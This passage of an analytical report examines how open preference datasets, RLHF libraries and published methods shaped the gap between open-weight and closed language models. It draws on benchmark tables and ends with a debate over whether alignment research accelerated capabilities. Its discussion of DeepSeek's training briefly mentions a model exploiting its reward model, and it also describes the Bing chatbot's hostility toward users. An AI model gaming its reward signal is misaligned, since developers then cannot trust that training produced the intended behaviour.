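| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
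| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IFEval (exact constraints) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training raised its AlpacaEval 2 score by 25.5 points and its AIME score by only 1.7. That stage combined preference rewards with checkable ones, so the effect of the 400 steps with preference rewards can't be isolated from the scores. But most of the gain was on the kind of test that preference training usually improves. R1-Zero had already reached 77.9 on AIME without preference data.

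DeepSeek assembled 66,000 preference pairs to train its reward model for helpfulness. It had V3 score each pair four times, in random answer order, and kept only pairs whose average score difference was greater than 1. A similar rule applied to the vitamin D example from UltraFeedback would keep the Llama and Falcon pair, whose scores differ by 1.25, and drop the Llama and GPT-4 pair, whose scores differ by 0.25. DeepSeek also balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers across the dataset. It trained a second reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe.

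DeepSeek used V3 to judge the pairs, with the prompt format of the Arena-Hard benchmark. The reward model therefore learned to predict verdicts reached in much the same way as the benchmark's, so R1's 16.7-point rise on Arena-Hard may overstate how much people would prefer its answers.

The 66,000 prompts came partly from users who had agreed to share their data and partly from open-source datasets, which DeepSeek does not name when describing the pairs. One of them may well be a dataset discussed earlier, but R1's training would still have used only its prompts, not its labels, just as Olmo 3 later reused UltraFeedback's prompts with new answers.

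DeepSeek stopped training on preference rewards after 400 steps because longer training could lead the model to exploit the reward model. It had trained on checkable rewards for thousands of steps without that problem. This difference explains much of the shift toward checkable tasks. A learned reward model stops being useful after a few hundred steps, but a developer with more compute can keep training against a reliable checker.

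### What preference judgments still do

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes RLVR as removing the need for human feedback. This description fits R1-Zero but not the assistants people use. Leading developers still need judgments for open-ended prompts such as the moon explanation, though their own models now provide many of these judgments.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which predates R1, gives V3's accuracy on RewardBench as 87.0%, about the same as the 86.7% for GPT-4o's best version. Letting V3 vote six times raised its accuracy to 89.6%. DeepSeek therefore used V3's votes as feedback on V3's own answers to open-ended questions, adopting UltraFeedback's general method without needing its labels. Only a month earlier, the Tülu 3 team was still using GPT-4o for most of its labels.

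*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the conventional reward model. For prompts without a checkable answer, DeepSeek writes rubrics, and a generative reward model judges each answer against them. A rubric for the moon prompt might require correct facts, words a young child knows, and no more than a few sentences. Unlike a conventional reward model, which returns only a number, a generative one can reason about the answer before scoring it.

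In V4, the model being trained also judges its own answers. DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train both its judging and its answers, and says this needs only a minimal set of human annotations. A model that grades itself may overlook its own mistakes. DeepSeek reports that the scoring is highly robust, but this is a developer's claim about its own method.

V4 also combines skills in a new way. DeepSeek first trained specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming, each with SFT and GRPO. It then trained a single student to match more than ten of them:

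$$L(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$, and $w_i$ is that specialist's weight. The student writes its own answers, and training moves its probability for each next token toward the specialist's. For example, if the student gives a mistaken step in a geometry problem a probability of 40% and the mathematics specialist gives it 2%, training would lower the student's probability. DeepSeek calls this on-policy distillation. The specialists are DeepSeek's own models, and the method replaced the final stage of mixed reinforcement learning used for V3.2.

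Nvidia has continued to invest in human labels and publish them. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), it trained reward models on a new set of human judgments and used those models to retrain Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The training algorithm, RLOO, has no critic, like GRPO, and compares each answer's reward with the average reward for the other answers to the same prompt.

| Model | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
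|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 8.29 | 62.4 | 52.5 |
| With Nvidia's earlier reward model | 9.04 | 80.7 | 58.9 |
| With the new English reward model | 9.24 | 87.0 | 60.0 |

An open human-labeled dataset could therefore still improve a strong assistant in 2025, even one that Meta had already post-trained. But all three are chat tests judged by a language model. Nemotron 70B had made similar gains on AlpacaEval 2 while losing points on most other tests, so these scores alone don't show that the retrained model was better overall.

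Nvidia chose RLOO because its earlier work with similar preference data had found RLOO substantially better than PPO and DPO. Meta had found DPO better than PPO. The two companies used different data and models, so both results may be right. A small team therefore can't simply copy the algorithm of whichever developer has the best model.

### The training inputs side by side

| Model | Open preference data | Developer's own judgments | Algorithm | Training software | Main gap in the account |
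|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 1.5 million comparisons, partly used | 1,418,091 human comparisons | Best-of-several selection, then PPO | No RLHF library named | Exact share of open data |
| Llama 3.1 405B | None named | Human comparisons | SFT and DPO, six rounds | PagedAttention for sampling | Number of comparisons |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Some prompts | 66,000 pairs judged by V3, 106,000 safety labels | SFT and GRPO | DeepSeek's own pipeline | Names of the open datasets |
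| DeepSeek-V4 | None named | Rubrics and a few human annotations | SFT, GRPO and on-policy distillation | DeepSeek's own framework | Number of annotations |
| Nemotron 70B | Nvidia's published HelpSteer2 data | The same | Reinforcement learning | Nvidia's own, also released | Meta's earlier post-training data |

Nemotron never led among open-weight models. The table includes it because its developer published the preference data, and because even this model began as Meta's assistant, whose data is private.

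### Who wrote the training software

Meta and DeepSeek had engineers who could write their own RLHF software. For Llama 2, Meta built its PPO training on FSDP, PyTorch's system for splitting a model across GPUs. FSDP worked well for training but made text generation about 20 times slower. Meta eliminated most of the slowdown by assembling the full weights on each machine before generating text. An iteration with the 70B model then took about 330 seconds, and a run of 200 to 400 iterations took between 18 and 37 hours. OpenRLHF and verl, which solved the same problem for other developers, became available only after Llama 2 was finished.

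DeepSeek built its own reinforcement-learning pipeline for R1, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes its training system as an extension of the one built for V3.2. The V4 system had to load more than ten specialist models, some potentially with a trillion parameters or more, and stored them outside the GPUs until needed. A university group would rarely need to handle so many models of that size.

Some of the libraries that outsiders use began as a developer's internal tools. Z.ai trains its GLM models with slime, which it released itself, and ByteDance helped create verl. When Z.ai uses slime, it gains nothing from the release, because it would have had the software anyway. Xiaomi, however, used another developer's library. It built the reinforcement-learning system for its 2025 model MiMo-7B on verl and added its own changes to speed up sampling. Using verl saved Xiaomi some work, but MiMo-7B was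 a small model and not among the leaders in the earlier table.

Methods have also moved from the leading developers to the libraries. DeepSeek researchers proposed GRPO, and TRL, verl and OpenRLHF later added support for it. Lambert and colleagues likewise say that Tülu 3 integrates partial details from proprietary methods. They published RLVR two months before R1 appeared, but the dates are too close to suggest that DeepSeek took the idea from them. The R1 paper credits Junxiao Song, one of its authors, with proposing GRPO and introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics. Work on open-weight models has therefore improved the open libraries as well as benefiting from them, and a count of shared methods would not separate the two effects.

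### Training on closed models' outputs

Developers may also have trained directly on the outputs of closed models. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers on a large scale. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect the account records the accusations are based on.

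DeepSeek says in the R1 paper that it trained the V3 base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added. Some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have indirectly picked up knowledge from those models. DeepSeek says it did not intentionally include text generated by OpenAI's models in the final phase of pretraining.

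This statement covers only pretraining, not post-training. A developer could use a closed model to write SFT examples or judge answers without putting any of that model's text into the pretraining data. For instance, the few thousand examples in R1's first stage would be enough to pass on a style of reasoning.

R1-Zero is the best evidence against the view that DeepSeek merely copied a closed reasoning model. Its reward depended on correct answers and formatting, so reinforcement learning could improve the model without anyone else's solutions. OpenAI also hid o1's full chain of reasoning from users, which left little for a competitor to copy. R1-Zero could still have benefited from solutions in its pretraining data. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3 was trained on a great deal of reasoning text and could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

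The Zephyr and Tülu 3 teams openly used closed models. The accusations concern secret use and false accounts, but the training itself could be very similar to what those teams did. If the accusations are true, closed models helped some of the open-weight leaders in much the same way as they helped the open datasets, and a developer with direct access to those models would have had little reason to download someone else's older GPT-4 outputs.

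### Has anyone near the top released their data?

In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues found that none of Chatbot Arena's top 50 models, closed or open-weight, had public post-training data. The leading open-weight developers don't appear to have changed their practice since. DeepSeek published R1's weights, several smaller models distilled from it and a long account of the method, but not the 66,000 preference pairs. V4's report gives the training objective but describes the rubrics only in general terms. These reports are far more informative than what most closed developers publish, but they lack the detail needed to repeat the training or trace where a particular prompt came from.

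Developers of lower-ranked models are more open. The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3's data, code and intermediate models in late 2025, and Nvidia has kept publishing human judgments. Neither case contradicts the 2024 observation, which was about the 50 models rated highest at the time. A developer that has paid for millions of comparisons or found a rubric that works has a commercial reason to keep that data or rubric private, and can do so while still releasing the model's weights.

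## How much of the narrowing the open releases explain

The leading developers keep their post-training data private, so outsiders cannot retrain Llama 3.1 or DeepSeek-R1 without the open releases and measure how much capability is lost. Any estimate has to come from comparisons between other models, and has to separate the effect of the open datasets and libraries from four other things that could have narrowed the gap.

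| Cause | Example | Do closed developers benefit too? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute and data | Meta used about 47 times as much compute for Llama 3.1 405B as for Llama 2 70B | Yes, and they often use more |
| Private post-training data | Meta's human comparisons for Llama 3.1 | They collect their own |
| Distillation | DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude's answers | Much less, since they already own the stronger models |
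| Published algorithms | Meta's use of DPO, which came from Stanford | Yes |
| Open datasets and libraries | HH-RLHF in Llama 2's reward models | Yes |

A cause narrows the gap only if it helps open-weight models more than closed ones. Distillation does this almost by definition, because a developer that is behind can train on the leading model's answers, while the leader has no better model to train on. Open preference datasets may have a milder effect of the same kind, because they give everyone a cheap version of the data OpenAI and Anthropic already had.

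### Why the shares need not add up to 100%

The causes overlap. UltraFeedback is an open dataset, but GPT-4 supplied its labels, so it is also a form of distillation, and most teams used it with DPO, a published algorithm. Even causes that don't overlap can depend on each other. Suppose a developer improves both its base model and its post-training data, with these average test scores (all four are invented):

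| | Old post-training data | New post-training data |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 40 | 45 |
| New base model | 55 | 70 |

Changing both the base model and the data adds 30 points. If the developer changes the base model first, the base adds 15 points and the data adds 15. If the developer changes the data first, the data adds only 5 points and the base adds 25.

Removing one change at a time from the finished model raises the same problem. Without the new data, the model would lose 15 points, or half of the 30-point gain. Without the new base, it would lose 25 points, or 83%. The shares add up to 133% because 10 of the 30 points appear only when the model has both changes, so both shares include them.

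One common solution is the Shapley value, which averages a cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. Here it gives the base 20 points and the data 10. Shapley values always add up to the total, but dividing the shared 10 points equally is a convention, not a measurement. They also don't measure the effect of nobody releasing the data, which would be the 15-point loss minus whatever the developer could have recovered with a substitute.

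### Holding the recipe fixed

The 2025 dataset comparison by Djuhera and colleagues includes a table of this kind. Both base models received the same Tülu 3 SFT data and then the same preference pairs.

| Average of 14 tests | SFT only | SFT and Tülu 3 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 | 54.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.6 | 59.6 |

The highest score is 9.5 points above the lowest. Averaged over the two orders, the better base accounts for about 6 of those points, a little under two thirds, and the preference pairs account for about 3.5. The base's share is 72% on MATH, but its contribution is negative on IFEval because Qwen scored lower than Llama both before and after preference training. The order hardly matters here, unlike in the invented example, and the preference pairs helped the weaker base slightly more.

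Using a larger base model improves scores more than DPO and RLVR do. Lambert and colleagues used nearly the same Tülu 3 recipe on the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, and the 70B model scored about 11 points higher, while DPO and RLVR together added 4.5 points at 8B. The recipe also worked on OLMo 2, so it doesn't depend on anything specific to Llama.

Comparisons between finished assistants are harder to interpret, because they change the base and the recipe at once. Tülu 3 8B and Alibaba's own Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct have similar averages, but their strengths are very different:

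| Test | Tülu 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 43.7 | 69.9 | −26.2 |
| HumanEval+ | 79.2 | 89.7 | −10.5 |
| MMLU | 68.2 | 76.6 | −8.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 34.5 | 29.0 | +5.5 |
| IFEval | 82.4 | 74.7 | +7.7 |
| Safety | 85.5 | 75.0 | +10.5 |
| PopQA | 29.1 | 18.1 | +11.0 |
| Average of 12 tests | 65.1 | 66.5 | −1.4 |

Much of the MATH deficit comes from the base model. After SFT on identical data, Qwen 2.5 7B was already 17.9 points ahead of Llama 3.1 8B, about two thirds of the 26.2-point deficit. Later training stages may shrink this difference, as preference training did in Djuhera and colleagues' experiments, so a safer estimate of the base model's share is a little over half. Alibaba's own post-training must account for the rest.

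At the larger size, Tülu 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct average 76.4 and 76.3, respectively, without DROP, a reading test. Including DROP gives Tülu a 3.4-point lead, but Qwen's score of 34.2 on that test is about 20 points below its own 7B version's, which looks like a formatting failure.

The line between base and post-trained models is also less clear than these comparisons suggest. Developers may include instruction data or other models' answers in pretraining, and the web pages used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 accidentally included such answers. Some of the apparent improvement in base models may therefore come from distillation.

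Controlled experiments support a large role for the base model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes models of 10 sizes, pretrained with 11 different compute budgets and then given the same number of puzzles in SFT. Among models of equal size, those with more pretraining stayed ahead after SFT. The models were tiny, though, and the largest compute budget was about 1/65,000 of what DeepSeek-V3.2 used.

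*Physics of Language Models* (2026) argues that a base model should already have the basic skills post-training builds on, such as retrieving a fact and combining it with another. Fine-tuning the whole model added missing skills only when it ran for about as long as pretraining.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further and claims that no amount of post-training can elicit a capability the model never acquired in pretraining. Its evidence is that SFT on 1,000 examples matched o1-preview's reasoning performance. The claim is probably too strong, given the earlier experiment in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine string operations in new ways. Even if it were true, it would only set a limit on what post-training can achieve, without showing how much post-training contributed to the narrowing. In the invented example, the new base model makes 70 points possible,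 but a developer with the old post-training data would still score only 55.

### What post-training is worth in compute

Researchers often express progress as the extra training compute a developer would have needed for the same improvement. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted the equation

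$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0+\beta_c\log_{10}c+\delta_t+\nu_j+\varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, and $c$ is its training compute. $\delta_t$ captures progress shared by all developers in period $t$, $\nu_j$ captures developer $j$'s own advantage, and $\varepsilon$ is what remains. Dividing an effect by $\beta_c$ converts it into compute. For shared progress between the first period and the last, this gives

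$$10^{\delta_t/\beta_c}=10^{0.692/0.789}\approx 7.5$$

A developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 to reach the same score. This figure reflects all shared progress, which includes better filtering of pretraining text and better model designs as well as post-training. A private dataset or a stronger teacher model would count toward a developer's own advantage.

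The estimate of shared progress rises sharply between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the second, which ended in June 2024, and then stays flat. UltraFeedback and DPO spread during the second period, as one would expect if they mattered a lot.

Two details weaken this evidence. Preference training hardly changes scores on exam questions, so it is unlikely to have caused much of the jump on MMLU-Pro. Among the 122 models from major developers, the factor is only about 2.2, which isn't statistically distinguishable from no shared progress.

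Shared progress also explains little of the improvement in the best models. The best score in the data, corrected for guessing, rose from 30.2% for Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the increase in compute alone would have been enough to produce this rise. But their compute figures for closed models are outside estimates, and they left out reasoning models.

That omission matters because the leading open-weight models have since improved a lot without much more training compute. The figures below come from Epoch AI, which measures compute in FLOP (arithmetic operations) and capability on its ECI scale.

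| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4 with about a fifth of the compute. Something other than scale must explain this, such as better data and model designs, longer reinforcement learning or distillation. But closed models improved about as fast over the same months, so whatever helped DeepSeek and Moonshot in 2025 did not narrow the gap.

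In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of post-trained models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of pretraining compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, this limit was 83% on IFEval and 54% on the hardest MATH problems. Base models were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval, so post-training has much more to add in mathematics and instruction following than in knowledge.

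Zhang and colleagues checked whether the limit rose over time. They fitted it separately to models released up to June 2024 and in each of the next two quarters, and tested each fit on models from the following quarter. The limit barely moved on four of six tests but kept rising in mathematics. During those months, many people were fine-tuning open-weight models with more open data and better libraries than before. If the open releases had been steadily improving the best post-training, the limit should have risen on more tests. The result doesn't rule out a larger effect before mid-2024, because the first period groups all earlier models together.

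Tülu 3 offers a way to price preference training itself. If Meta trained the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, the larger one took about nine times as much compute, and it scored 11.1 points higher with nearly the same recipe. At that exchange rate, the 4.5 points from DPO and RLVR at 8B were worth

$$10^{\,4.5\times 0.94/11.1}\approx 2.4$$

times the compute, where 0.94 is the base-10 logarithm of the size ratio. The same calculation gives a factor of 2.0 at 70B. Without the chat and safety tests, the factors fall to 2.1 and 1.6. Two sizes of one model are a thin basis for an exchange rate, so "roughly double" is as precise as this estimate can be.

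Better SFT examples helped much more. Switching from the Tülu 2 SFT data to the Tülu 3 data raised the 8B model's score by 11.8 points, slightly more than moving from 8B to 70B did. Closed models generated a large part of the newer data, so this is mainly evidence for the value of good example answers and distillation, not of preference datasets.

### The case for a large effect

One can reasonably argue that the open releases mattered a great deal. They made it easier to enter the field, so many more people ran experiments and published the results. Researchers tested new methods on UltraFeedback because other researchers used it too. Students learned post-training with TRL and later took jobs in industry, and companies built on the shared software instead of writing their own. A list of a model's training data would omit most of these effects.

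The gap with closed models depends on the best open-weight model, and every leader in Epoch's table came from a well-funded company. Developers could certainly train a good small assistant with little compute, since Zephyr's runs took only a few hours on 16 GPUs. But these assistants narrow the gap only if a leading developer learns something from them.

The evidence on methods is better. Meta used DPO for Llama 3.1 after Zephyr and Tülu 2 showed that it worked on open data. DeepSeek used its own model to judge pairs of answers, much as UltraFeedback used GPT-4. Neither case proves that the open datasets were necessary, since Meta ran its own comparison of DPO and PPO, and Anthropic had already described AI feedback in 2022.

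DPO also helped mostly by making training cheaper. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO performed slightly better on average, so without DPO, Meta would probably have paid for more compute and ended up with a similar model.

Developers near the top reuse some open RLHF software, but only to a limited extent, and Meta and DeepSeek wrote their own systems. The libraries also help the next tier of companies, such as Xiaomi, which uses verl. Some of those companies may later take the lead, in which case the libraries would have helped narrow the gap after a delay.

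The argument that open releases helped train engineers may be the most important, and it is the hardest to test. One could count how many post-training engineers at Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot first worked with open datasets. Without that count, a large effect from training people is possible, but there is little evidence for it.

### The case for a small effect

One objection to crediting the open releases with much of the narrowing is that developers also used private preference data. This objection is strong for Llama 3.1 and the DeepSeek models, whose developers produced their own preference judgments, but weaker for Llama 2, because Meta trained its reward models partly on open comparisons.

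The release dates are evidence against a steady effect of open data, but they are consistent with a one-time gain after UltraFeedback came out in 2023.

Developers could have obtained similar preference labels without the open datasets, which is the better reason to expect that the releases had a small effect. In 2023, any developer could buy GPT-4's judgments directly. Labeling UltraFeedback's prompts took about half a million requests, which a company able to pretrain a leading model could easily have afforded. By 2024, an open-weight judge gave labels about as useful as GPT-4o's.

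An open release saves a developer at most the time it would have taken to build a replacement. A large company might have replaced UltraFeedback in weeks and a dataset like HelpSteer2 in perhaps a few months. A university group might never have managed to replace HelpSteer2.

### Bounds on the direct and indirect effects

The direct effect of the open releases is what a leading model gained from training on open preference data or with an open library. The indirect effect includes what it gained from methods, published experiments and people. Both effects can be roughly bounded for July 2023 to July 2024, when the gap on Epoch's index fell from 13 points to 2.

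Llama 3.1 405B scored 15 points higher than Llama 2 70B and was trained with 47 times as much compute. If compute had produced the entire rise, each doubling would have added about 2.7 points. In Tülu 3, preference training and RLVR together added roughly as much as one doubling of compute. So even if Meta's preference training had been entirely open, and Llama 2 had had none, that training would explain only about 3 of the 11 points by which the gap narrowed.

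Both assumptions are far too generous. Llama 2 Chat already had extensive preference training, so only the improvement since then could count. Meta also names no open preference data for Llama 3.1. The direct effect on the gap in July 2024 was therefore probably between zero and one point, or less than a tenth of the narrowing. (The calculation doesn't cover Yi-34B or DeepSeek-V2, which led in between.)

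The regression by Mertens and colleagues gives a loose upper limit on the indirect effect. In their units, a 47-fold increase in compute adds about 1.3 and two years of shared progress add about 0.7, so shared progress of every kind would account for about a third of Meta's improvement, or 5 points. Open post-training research can be only part of that third, which also includes advances in pretraining.

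Closed developers could read the same papers, so some of the benefit to open models did not narrow the gap. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already worked out much of this themselves, so they gained less. An indirect effect of between zero and 3 points seems plausible. This range is a judgment, not a measurement, and good evidence for the argument about trained people could justify a higher figure.

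The gap between open-weight and closed models did not generally narrow after January 2025. By then, the open releases probably had almost no direct effect on the leading open-weight developers, because they had their own judges and problems with checkable answers. The releases may have indirectly kept the gap from growing further, but nobody has a comparison that would show this.

The effect was much larger for small teams. Without open data and software, the Zephyr team would have needed its own labels and training code, and very likely would not have built the model. The open releases did far more to expand who could do post-training than to narrow the gap between the best open-weight model and closed models.

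### Did alignment researchers speed up capabilities?

Some of RLHF's developers were alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend. Other people worried about AI risk have argued that this work backfired by making language models more useful and attracting investment. The best-known defense of the work is *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023). Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021 and led the team for part of that time.

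Christiano argued that researchers need to implement basic solutions before they can study harder alignment problems, and that RLHF supplies parts for more ambitious methods. He thought RLHF had little commercial importance at the time, because imitation learning (in effect SFT) worked nearly as well, and that companies would have developed it anyway where it became important. He also worried that holding it back would lead people to underestimate what models could do and make later progress more abrupt. His "wild" guess was that his own work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

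ChatGPT had come out two months earlier, and one critic in the comments found this hard to believe. The critic thought that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The critic also doubted that others would have done the work soon, and argued that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab to have set up its own RLHF process by then.

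Christiano replied that RLHF had made only a modest difference between two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which had supervised training, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. He thought the free chat interface mattered more, along with general progress since GPT-3 that the public hadn't noticed. Another commenter pointed out that the two models may also have had different pretraining data, so comparing them may not isolate the effect of RLHF.

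Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first seemed. The critic put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which made $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano was willing to accept that. Neither had a way to measure how far the release of ChatGPT had brought artificial general intelligence forward. Christiano guessed one to four weeks. The critic's figure was 8 to 16 weeks, partly because money drawn in by ChatGPT seemed more likely to go directly into building such systems.

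A second commenter argued that the alignment researchers had achieved nothing if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and had done harm if not. Christiano rejected both claims, replying that doing something sooner or differently still matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. The first point also applies to open datasets. If someone else would have built a dataset like UltraFeedback six months later, its release still had an effect, but only for about six months.

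Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, soon became a new example in the argument. Many users found it hostile, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. The critic took its failure as evidence that supervised training alone could not produce a viable product. Another participant thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since older supervised models didn't repeat themselves the way Sydney did. Nobody outside Microsoft knew how the company had trained the model, so the example couldn't settle the question.

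Tülu 3 later provided better evidence, which partly supports both sides. SFT alone took the 8B model to within 4.5 points of its final average, which fits Christiano's view that imitation works nearly as well. But DPO nearly tripled the model's AlpacaEval score, and ChatGPT's success depended on the kind of quality that chat tests such as AlpacaEval try to measure. And many of the answers that Tülu 3 imitated came from GPT-4 models that OpenAI had trained with human feedback, which may be part of why imitation now works so well.

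Christiano wrote in a footnote, added after the first reactions, that people overestimate how much RLHF changes a system's behavior compared with the alternatives. The dispute also shifted from doing such research to publishing it. People were still citing his essay in May 2024 in a LessWrong discussion titled *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*.

Anthropic released HH-RLHF from a project meant to make an assistant helpful and harmless, so it is a useful test of whether publishing such data greatly speeds up capabilities. There is little evidence that it did. When Ivison and colleagues trained on it, the only sizeable gain was in truthfulness. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues used 7,132 prompts from OpenAssistant and 41,635 from UltraFeedback, but none from HH-RLHF.

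The clearest use of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset in a leading model was for safety, in the reward model used to train Llama 2 Chat to refuse harmful requests. The accompanying paper may have had more influence because it described the whole process, including collecting new judgments weekly, which Meta later did too. Critics of open publication therefore have a stronger case against sharing methods than against sharing the dataset. But methods also came from outside alignment research. DeepSeek developed GRPO and ByteDance helped develop verl, so much of the later progress in open reinforcement learning would probably have happened even if alignment researchers had published nothing after 2022.
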